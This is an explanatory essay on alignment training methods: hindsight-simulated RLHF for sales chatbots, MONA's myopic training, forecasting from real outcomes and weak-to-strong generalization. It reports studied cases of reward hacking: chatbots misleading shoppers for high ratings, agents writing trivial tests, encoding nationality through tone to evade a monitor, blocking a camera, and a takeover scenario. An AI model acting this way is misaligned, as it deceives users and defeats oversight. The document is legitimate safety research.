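The theorem covers only the error from cutting the future short, not errors in a simulation. For simulated outcomes, Liang and colleagues rely on a separate argument, which they say holds even if the policy's own model of the world produces the simulation. This argument requires that the conversation not influence the simulator's beliefs about the facts. If the simulator is a language model, developers can meet this condition by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The simulator may still be wrong about a television, but nothing the chatbot tells the customer can add to that error.

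### From advice to rating

Liang and colleagues tested the method on online shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions and laptops for shopping. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three options, but the customer had to ask about the features and sometimes the price. Some listings left a feature unspecified.

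Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. The chatbots were two smaller Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing gave no resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that A and C met the requirement, then contradicted itself by recommending B as the cheapest television with 8K, and the customer bought B. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C, and the customer bought it. If an unspecified resolution counts as a failure, the first purchase scores −1 and the second scores 1.

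To train the chatbots, the researchers had the simulated customer visit two shops and say which had served her better. Suppose one shop recommends B and the other C. If she judges straight after the conversations, she will probably prefer the shop that seems to save her $428. With hindsight, she makes her purchases before judging, and the simulator reports whether each television meets her requirement. She learns that B doesn't and chooses the shop that recommended C. Her choice becomes a training example in favour of the honest answer.

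The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each setting and used them to train the chatbot in two ways. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), they fitted a reward model and trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), they adjusted the chatbot to favour the chosen conversations without a separate reward model.

### Satisfied customers and bad purchases

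These are the average results for Llama 2 7B in the online shop. Liang and colleagues converted the one-to-five satisfaction ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the evaluator judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
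| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After simulated outcomes | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Chatbots trained on immediate ratings satisfied almost all customers but left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. During this training, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. Training with hindsight made the average purchase worthwhile, but only slightly, on a scale where the best possible purchase scores 1. When customers rated immediately, the gap between satisfaction and utility was larger with PPO than with DPO. In the restaurant and course settings, training Llama 3 8B on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while training with hindsight raised utility.

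In these experiments, one model was both the customer and the simulator, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, chose questions to ask a chatbot, read its prewritten answers, and decided what to buy. Participants rated the chatbot, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product, which counted as regret.

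| Result with people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so people could not tell during the conversation which chatbot was serving them badly. This is better evidence for the argument than the simulated results, although the purchases were imaginary. "Hindsight" meant learning a single fact about the purchase, in a study that took about five minutes. A real customer may take months to discover a fault, or never discover it.

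In a separate check, people compared shops in ten of the training scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the majority's preference in all ten and made the same purchasing decisions as people 95% of the time. These results support using it as a stand-in for shoppers, but ten scenarios are too few to estimate how often it would misjudge them.

The effects also spread beyond shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises invented information, Llama 3 8B was right on 57% of question-answering examples before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after hindsight training. On a group of hallucination tests from the TrustLLM benchmark, it averaged 44% before training, 43% with immediate ratings and 50% with hindsight. The hindsight-trained model was also slightly less likely to change its answers to suit a user's opinions, and it refused more requests for private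 information. Its training used only shopping conversations, so rewarding honest sales advice may have strengthened a more general habit of honesty.

### Errors in the simulation

Training gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead a simulator that never sees the conversation, but the chatbot can still learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the simulator predicts that laptop X will last six years and laptop Y five, when X really lasts two. Training will reward the chatbot for recommending X, even if everything it tells the customer is true. More training will make it recommend X more consistently, and simulated hindsight will never reveal the problem.

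Using the policy's own model as the simulator makes such mistakes harder to notice, because both may have learned the same error. If the model has wrongly learned that a product is durable, the chatbot will recommend it and the simulator will predict that it lasts. In the experiment, utility was only slightly lower with the chatbot's own model as the simulator than with the larger one. However, the simulator had to determine whether a product had a particular feature, which is much easier than predicting how long a laptop will last or whether a career will suit someone.

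It may also be hard to keep the conversation from the simulator when the advice is a plan. If a customer asks which television to buy, the simulator needs to know only which one they bought. If someone asks how to open a restaurant, the outcome depends on the details of the plan, so the simulator has to read them. An optimistic sales forecast in the plan could then mislead the simulator as well as the customer. Developers could pass on only the actions, but somebody would have to decide which sentences describe actions and which make claims about their effects.

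Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. They expect the method to improve as models get better at predicting the world. Better prediction could plausibly reduce errors that come from ignorance, but a more capable policy will also be better at finding the errors that remain.

### Seeing only some of the consequences

Even accurate hindsight can leave out something important. In another of the shopping examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770 respectively, but the chatbot, trained with hindsight, told her that only A did. She bought A, got the racks she wanted and had no reason to complain, although B would have saved her $180. The purchase scored 770/950, or 0.81.

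The customer learned only about the dishwasher she had bought. In the human study, people who bought nothing got no further information, so if a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase, their satisfaction with it would not have fallen when the outcomes were revealed. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle hindsight", in which the evaluator receives full information about the outcome. This aligned satisfaction with utility, but such information is rarely available outside a simulation.

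Lang and colleagues, who showed how a limited view can reward an assistant for hiding error messages, also classify the failures that result. Let $G$ be the true value of a course of events and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value that the evaluator assigns to it from what she sees. Her errors are

$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is how much she overestimates the value and $E^-$ how much she underestimates it. The theory compares a trained policy with the policy that is truly best for her, and defines two failures using the averages of these errors:

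- Deceptive inflation means that the trained policy looks better than the best policy and causes more overestimation.
- Overjustification means that the trained policy causes less underestimation than the best policy, but is truly worse.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), Emmons, one of the theory's developers, explains these failures with the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, because it makes the house look cleaner than it is. Taking a detour through the living room so that his parents see him carrying the broom is overjustification, because he is cleaning but takes longer and interrupts their television programme to prove it.

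Suppose an assistant installs software for a user. A successful installation is worth 5 to her if it leaves no message in the log, and 4 if it fills the log with text she would rather not read. A skipped installation is worth 0 and also leaves no message. If she sees no message and thinks there is a 60% chance that the installation succeeded, she values the result at 3. The assistant therefore earns more reward by filling the log, which she values at 4, than by installing the software without a message. Filling the log stops her from underestimating the assistant's work, but the installation is then worth 1 point less to her.

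Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of the two failures must occur when RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly best and rejects the one that is. They assume that the same events always produce the same observations, that the evaluator chooses by the logistic formula, and that training finds the policy that looks best to her. The proof needs little more than the definitions. Write $J$ for a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent value. Then

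$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

where the bars denote averages. The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy and a lower true value, so $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be larger. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

Emmons told Filan that deceptive inflation is deliberately defined without reference to what the policy intends or knows. Filan suggested that a developer might welcome some overjustification, because it keeps the overseer informed about what the AI is doing. Losing a little efficiency could be reasonable if it makes faults in the next version easier to find.

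As a remedy, Lang and colleagues proposed an algorithm that corrects for the evaluator's beliefs. They tested it on four versions of the installation task, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method chose the right action in three versions, while ordinary RLHF chose the wrong one in all four. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

The correction can't fix the remaining failure because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases. If she considers them equally likely and their average value is 5, the true values could both be 5, or they could be 0 without suppression and 10 with it. A policy trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors.

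When there is no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the values the algorithm infers. But outside an experiment, nobody has a complete list of what an evaluator would believe after every possible observation, and beliefs differ between people. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what she expects about the things she cares about, letting her question the policy, or adding some expensive evaluations in which she sees everything. In the shop, the last suggestion might mean occasionally checking all three dishwashers.

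### Learning from events that have happened

Developers who can wait for real outcomes can use them to avoid the errors in a simulation. Some have begun with forecasting, where the outcome is often public and clear. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to search the web and predict events due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range.

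Each evening at 20:00, the system gave a model 500 questions, and the model made four attempts at each one. The system stored the searches, reasoning and predictions. At 20:30 the next day, it looked up the answers, filled in the missing rewards and trained the model. If the model gave an event probability $p$, and $z$ was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the reward was

$$-(p - z)^2$$

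This rule, known as the Brier score without the minus sign, encourages honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, predicting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while predicting 90% gives 0.25.

After eight days, all three models predicted better, and their probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But the models could look up betting odds and prediction markets, which combine many people's forecasts. Han and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but did not measure its effect, so the models may have learned partly to find and copy those forecasts.

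Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no answer when the system checked, because websites had not updated or the event had been postponed. The system discarded these questions instead of checking again later, which kept training simple but favoured events with prompt results, even within a one-day horizon.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, avoided the wait by using past events. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, on 5,120 questions about what would happen days or weeks after a given prediction date. The model was given only news published before that date, and every outcome came after its knowledge cutoff. Another model, which had access to later news, determined what had happened without seeing the prediction. Liang and colleagues require a similar separation between the simulator and the conversation, but in *Future-as-Label*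 the outcome comes from later reporting.

On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better). The original model was barely better than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from about 22 percentage points to 10. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters but without this training.

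A model can learn from forecasting much more easily than from giving advice, because predicting the temperature in Dallas doesn't change it. One outcome can therefore score all of the model's predictions. Advice can change what happens, so nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to. Old records don't solve this problem, since they contain the results of what other people did.

A simulation can provide the missing comparison. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a simulated small business whose early history researchers can replay exactly. They restore the business to its state on a morning between day 60 and day 85, then let a model continue from there four times. All four continuations face the same random events, so any difference in profit comes from the model's decisions. This makes credit assignment much easier, but,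 as in RLHS, whether the lessons apply to a real business depends on the simulation.

### Late rewards and long-term plans

Developers may want to reward late results simply because this makes their systems more useful. AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes how a company could train a powerful system, Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of task, and how this could lead to an AI takeover. In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that a company racing its competitors would prefer training it could finish quickly, so Alex would probably care mostly about near-term results and be more short-sighted than the people running the company.

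A reply argued that the company could train Alex quickly and still reward results that appeared later. Even if each task lasted only an hour, the company could immediately give Alex its best guess at the right reward, then revise it as more information came in. There would always be a reward good enough for training, and the revisions would teach Alex to plan further ahead, a skill the company would badly want. The commenter conceded that this might make Alex care about outcomes months away, which seemed close to what a major danger would require.

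Suppose an action loses 1 point this week and gains 3 points six months later. If the reward is final at the end of the week, the action receives a reward of −1 and the policy learns to avoid it. If the company revises the reward after six months, the action receives 2 and the policy learns to take it. This revision is useful when the action is training a new employee or repairing a roof. But the same training could also reward the strategy that worried Hubinger, gaining trust now and exploiting it later, unless the evaluator noticed the exploitation and counted it against the policy.

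The experiments with real forecasts give some support to both sides. Han and colleagues store a model's behaviour and add the reward the next day, so delayed rewards are practical. But they threw away a third of their questions instead of waiting longer, as you would expect of developers who value speed. Neither forecasting experiment tests whether a model learns to pursue distant goals, because both reward it for predicting events rather than causing them.

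With simulated hindsight, evaluators don't have to wait to see long-term consequences, because a model can describe the next two years in a few seconds. By the theorem, an evaluator who cares about the distant future needs to see a long stretch of consequences to judge accurately. But when RLHS rewards a policy for consequences two years away, it also gives the policy practice at influencing events that far ahead. The shopping chatbot could only talk to a customer who made one purchase, whereas an agent that acts by itself for months would have many more ways to use that skill.

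The effect of revised rewards also depends on what the policy has learned to value. If it wants a high recorded reward, it may act now to please whoever will control the record later. An essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers whether such a system might help a rival country or another AI take over because it expected a reward afterwards. The essay adds that developers could also promise later rewards to make a system safer. A policy that had learned to care about not hurting people, rather than about reward, would have no reason to respond to either promise. Developers who don't know which kind of policy they have trained could avoid late rewards and base rewards on the overseer's predictions instead, but they would lose any information that only the actual results could provide.

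## Myopic training with approval: rewarding foresight instead of results

In his podcast interview, David Lindner described a training method that he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It takes its long-term guidance from an overseer's predictions instead of from results. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) wanted to prevent bad behaviour that overseers cannot detect. They compare the behaviour that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Methods such as recursive reward modelling try to widen the lit area, while MONA removes the policy's incentive to act outside it.

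"Myopic" means that each action is trained only on the reward for the current step. "Non-myopic approval" is the part of that reward based on the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

### Two sources of foresight

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy learns to plan because later rewards count towards earlier actions. Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ the action and $r$ the reward. Ordinary training looks for a policy whose actions maximise

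$$r(s_i,a_i) + E\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's forecast:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. Developers can apply this by letting the policy carry out a whole task, splitting the record into single steps, and running a standard algorithm on each step as if it were a complete task.

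Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns reward by passing those tests. In an invented example, thorough tests earn an approval of 0.9, but the program then fails some of them and earns 0.7. Easy tests earn an approval of 0.8, and the program passes them all and earns 1.0. Without discounting, ordinary training reinforces writing easy tests, because they lead to a total of 1.8 rather than 1.6. MONA reinforces writing thorough tests, because it compares only 0.9 with 0.8 when it trains the first step. The overseer only has to approve of easy tests slightly less than thorough ones, even if she hasn't discovered why the agent might want them.

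In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call these two sources of planning "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". The approach descends from Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly instead of pursuing goals of their own. MONA also resembles process supervision, in which developers score individual steps. But they usually still train the policy to maximise the total score, so the policy can learn to take a step because that step makes high scores easier to get later.

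Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA removes this incentive. The policy can still gain by influencing the approval it receives now, for instance by misleading the overseer about the current step.

MONA therefore addresses only some forms of reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want). For example, it has no effect on a chatbot that flatters its user within a single answer. MONA's designers argue that hacks completed in one step are usually easier to catch and less harmful. A policy has more ways to deceive its overseer in ten steps than in one. It can interfere with the evaluation before it misbehaves, or move gradually into situations that people don't understand.

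The length of a step matters a great deal. Lindner told Filan on AXRP that developers should choose the longest step in which the system could not cause catastrophic harm. For example, they might let a research agent work for an hour and judge its approach, rather than wait a day and judge the result. Chatbot developers already do something similar, since they typically train on one answer at a time. But a safe step for a highly capable agent might be very short, and nobody knows how short it would have to be.

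### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which an unwanted multi-step strategy would earn more reward than the intended behaviour. Ordinary training and MONA used the same feedback on each step but differed in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

The programming environment worked like the example above. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. A fixed copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests so easy that nearly trivial programs could pass them. It earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did much worse on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent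 wrote more varied tests and better programs. The researchers ran each training method ten times.

Filan asked why MONA had worked here, since an easy test can be as correct as a thorough one. If both earned the same approval, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either, and the result would depend on its initial habits. Lindner thought the rater probably favoured fuller tests without being told to, though the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considered the rater a reasonable stand-in for a person, who would also find it odd to see the same test repeatedly. So MONA's success in this environment probably depended on the rater having at least a vague preference for the better behaviour.

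In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted it to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any summary that referred to it. They had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A decision earned 1 if it matched the data and −1 if it didn't. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

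$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The agent trained in the ordinary way scored close to 1, although the monitor gave it almost no penalties. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, its reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its reward.

The overseer's approval may have contributed little to this result. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, and the outcome was much the same. They think the model already tended to leave nationality out. MONA's training also didn't reward the first step for producing a useful summary. Lindner suggested that the model simply repeated the five to ten relevant facts in each short application. The loan environment is good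 evidence that blocking later rewards can prevent a hack, but weak evidence that approval can teach an agent to prepare for a later step.

The third environment was a simple game on a grid of 16 squares. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each move, so it could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. Ordinary training taught it to do this, while MONA taught it to push in one box and stop.

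The researchers could vary the training more easily in the game. When they counted rewards from more of the later steps, the agent became better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed some of those later rewards to learn the task reliably. In another test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed the habit, so MONA must do more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

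They also tried an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders experimented with collusion but went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The researchers therefore had no hack on which to test their method, and they suspected a problem with the training.

### Credit assignment returns to the overseer

MONA usually yields less measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't optimise for the total. This was harmless in the programming environment, where ordinary training got its extra reward from bad programs, but it would matter in Go, where the agent might miss moves like AlphaGo's move 37.

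Leike and colleagues wanted to avoid this limit in 2018 by leaving credit assignment to the agent. They expected that an agent trained on ratings of how promising each step is, like one trained on demonstrations, would seldom become far better than people. In MONA, credit assignment returns to the overseer, who must recognise a good step before seeing its results.

A theorem by Farquhar and colleagues shows that the agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose she forecasts how well she would do if she took over after the agent's next action. Write $V(s)$ for her average result from situation $s$, and $s'$ for the situation after the action. MONA then chooses the action with the highest value of

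$$r(s,a) + E[V(s')]$$

The evaluator's own choice is one of the agent's options, so the agent does at least as well as she would. An agent that imitated her perfectly would only match her. The theorem assumes that her forecasts of her own results are accurate and that training finds the best action.

Suppose the overseer is a chess player who would win 50% of the time after her own choice of move. A move she would not have considered gives her a 60% chance, so MONA would teach it to the agent. A third move would give a much stronger player a 90% chance, but she would follow it up badly and win only 40% of the time. MONA would not teach this move, while an agent in ordinary training might learn both the move and how to follow it up. The overseer can give the agent more freedom by forecasting how well the agent would continue, instead of how well she would, but then she has to recognise the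 strength of a plan she could not carry out.

The 2018 objection is therefore correct that there is a limit, but the limit can be higher than the overseer's own ability. Filan proposed measuring how much higher by training a Go program with approval from another program that plays like a strong amateur. He thought a good overseer might approve even move 37, because professionals seemed to begin to understand it once they saw it. Some opening moves that computers discovered look bad at first but make sense about ten moves later, in a game that typically lasts 200. An overseer who could look that far ahead might approve them.

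Lindner expected that MONA could produce significantly superhuman systems, though perhaps less capable ones than ordinary training could produce with an accurate reward. As an example, he said that he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he wouldn't have thought of it himself. This supports the view that people can approve of ideas they couldn't produce, but students write their proposals for a supervisor to understand. An agent's best plan might not be explainable in terms its overseer knows.

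Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They preferred closer monitoring, since developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. But they warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training, because the policy may learn to evade the monitor, as it did with the loans. They would consider MONA sooner for developers who could not accept even rare hidden failures and did not trust their monitor to catch them all.

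### How results can leak into approval

MONA's protection depends on where the overseer gets her forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts whether the step would help if she finished the task herself.
2. She predicts how useful the step would be if the agent continued.
3. She asks a more capable predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
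4. She finishes the task herself, in reality or in an accurate simulation, and bases her approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and she judges the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality. If she calculates approval from its rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning would, MONA loses its benefit.

To test approval based on results, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each loan summary, then used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the fixed model's decisions changed accordingly. The agent's summaries received no reward from its own later step, but the approval contained the same information.

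Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a warning about the hindsight simulation that Liang's team proposed for chatbots. They would rather use foresight and deal with flattery and other single-step hacks in other ways. The two sets of experiments are compatible, however, because whether hindsight helped or did harm depended on how well the result measured success. The simulated shoppers learned whether a product met their requirement, which was what they cared about, while the loan agent's reward measured agreement with data that the researchers considered unfair.

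Christiano recognised in 2019 that past results can have a similar effect even when the overseer never sees the result of the current step. If she has learned from old loan summaries that a certain tone tends to precede successful decisions, she may approve of that tone without knowing why it works. Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval that developers work out backwards from results, but an experienced overseer who can't check what the current action caused still remembers the results of similar actions.

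Filan observed that the danger is greatest when the overseer has an intermediate amount of knowledge. If she can't tell that a plan will lead to high reward, she has no reason to approve of it. If she sees that the reward will come from cheating, she will disapprove. She is most likely to make a mistake if she can predict the reward but not the cheating. For example, an agent might propose a new company structure that she correctly expects to be profitable, without realising that the profits will come from something she would reject. Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought it less likely than the other two cases. He said the team had no general way to design approval that avoids it.

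Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection to myopic training in 2020. He argued that an overseer can be fooled by the future she imagines. If an agent is writing a book, she may approve of the first paragraph because she pictures a bestseller, without noticing that the book she pictures is propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that a policy that already planned this way could do well under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to produce one, because the early steps would earn nothing for making later deception possible. Filan replied that a series of small changes, each slightly more appealing to a mistaken overseer, could produce such a policy. Lindner disputed only how often this would happen.

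Some knowledge of results is probably harmless. In the discussion under the blog post, one of the researchers recommended letting the overseer see what happens immediately after each action. If an agent trying to book a restaurant table clicks on the menu by mistake, the overseer can see that the wrong page has opened and correct the mistake. One step of hindsight is too little for her to reward a plan for results that come much later.

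Results can also influence a model's training indirectly, if its overseer is trained on them. A commenter suggested that a trusted but weaker model could make the decisions, while a stronger model earned reward for giving advice that the weaker one approved. One of the researchers objected that if developers trained the weaker model to get good results, it would learn to accept whatever advice the stronger model gave. The stronger model would then no longer be limited to plans that the weaker one understood.

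### Replacing the perfect overseer

In the main version of the camera game, approval came from a policy that already performed the task as intended, so the researchers had an overseer with perfect foresight. Real developers will not have one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this overseer with two simple models trained on records of the game. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two.

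| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data DeepMind released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the full experiment. The third comes from a small trial by Heath, with 1,536 training steps instead of about a million. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might make the agent competent, or bring the hack back. Most of the trials also used a single run, so another random starting point could change the result.

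The learned overseer had another advantage that developers may lack, a model that had learned specifically to recognise the hack. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases where nobody knows what the hack looks like. Lindner said in 2025 that the method still needed a realistic demonstration, because nobody would build a coding agent the way his team had for its experiment. He suggested starting with a task for which researchers want the best possible agent, and then comparing ways of giving approval.

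## Weak-to-strong training: a student that knows more than its supervisor

MONA and recursive reward modelling both need an overseer who can recognise good work, alone or with help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small language model as the supervisor, left its mistakes uncorrected, and tested whether a more capable model could learn from its judgements and still outperform it. A commenter on Christiano's essay had suggested a very similar experiment with a child's answers.

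Leike co-led the OpenAI team that worked on this problem. He told Filan in 2023 that people would not be able to check all the work of the automated alignment researchers his team hoped to build.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

For each task, the researchers trained three models:

1. A small model, the supervisor, learned the task from half of the data, with correct labels.
2. The supervisor labelled the other half, making some mistakes, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels.
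3. Another copy of the larger model trained on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best result one could expect from the student.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had previously been trained only to continue text. That training used about ten million times as much computation for the largest model as for the smallest.

The student might learn to reproduce the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, because training rewards it for doing so. But it might already be able to do the task. For example, a model that can write complicated code can probably tell, at least to some extent, whether a program does what the user asked. In that case, the labels only have to indicate which of its existing abilities the developers want it to use.

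Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the recovered share is 12/20, or 0.6. A share of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a share of 1 means it does as well as if every label had been correct. The share is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. It doesn't show how large the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was. A student that scores 61.2%, with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 62%, also recovers 0.6, but a gain of 1.2 points could easily be chance. Developers of a superhuman system could not calculate the share on tasks that nobody can judge, because they would have no correct labels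 to train the ceiling model on.

### Language, chess and reward models

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

The language tasks were 22 sets of two-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Larger students recovered more than smaller ones with the same supervisor.

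In chess puzzles, where the models had to name the best move, larger students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap. The share was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

The results were worst for reward modelling, in which the models predicted which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The comparisons came from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that recovers 10% of the gap scores 62%.

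This matters for recursive reward modelling, because each agent learns from a reward model trained on the assisted evaluator's judgements. If a large reward model corrected most of the evaluator's mistakes, her assistants would not have to be very good. At a recovered share of 10%, the assistants have to prevent nearly all the mistakes. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, but they did not know why reward modelling did so much worse than the language tasks.

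The researchers raised the recovered share by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to continue the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred. When they also stopped training at the best moment, the share reached 30–40%, but they needed the correct labels to find that moment. Even full recovery would only match a reward model trained directly on people's choices, including their mistakes.

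### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues got their best results on the language tasks by training the student partly on its own opinion. Suppose each question has the answer "yes" or "no". Let $w$ be the supervisor's probability for "yes" and $\hat{s}$ the student's current verdict, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The student then trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat{s}$$

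where $\alpha$ is the weight of its own verdict. This weight starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. The researchers call the method an auxiliary confidence loss, because it rewards the student for being confident.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student's answer stays "yes". Once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, the target is always on the same side of 50% as the student's answer. The supervisor's labels can therefore reverse that answer only early in training, while the student is still learning from them what the task is.

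With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median recovered share on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly harmed smaller students. It also needs questions with few possible answers and a rough idea of how often each answer is correct, because the researchers set the cut-off for rounding so that half of the student's verdicts were "yes".

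If the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is right, training with the same formula will usually leave the student wrong and make it more confident. Burns and colleagues therefore assume that a model which has only learned to continue text has no long-term goals and no reason to deceive anyone. They also assume that it has a natural concept of what its developers want from it, such as honesty, and that the developers would endorse this concept if they knew what the model knows. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later proposal, puts more emphasis on finding out whether the strong model knows the correct answer, and argues that this should guide any attempt to improve on weak labels.

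### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Without the confidence loss, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, the two must agree on a wrong answer at least 15% of the time. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the labels once, because it learned the task early and the supervisor's mistakes later. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the recovered share.

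A student copies more of its supervisor's mistakes when it can predict them. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues compared two equally accurate sets of labels for science questions. When the supervisor's errors followed a pattern that the student could reproduce exactly, the student was barely more accurate than its labels. When the errors were random, it became much more accurate than its labels, because random errors in both directions gave it nothing consistent to learn.

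The researchers then made copying as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's opinion to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average recovered share fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This is the most worrying result in the paper, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. The students in the main experiments had never learned to predict small language models, and larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did. A superhuman model might find a human supervisor's mistakes easier to copy.

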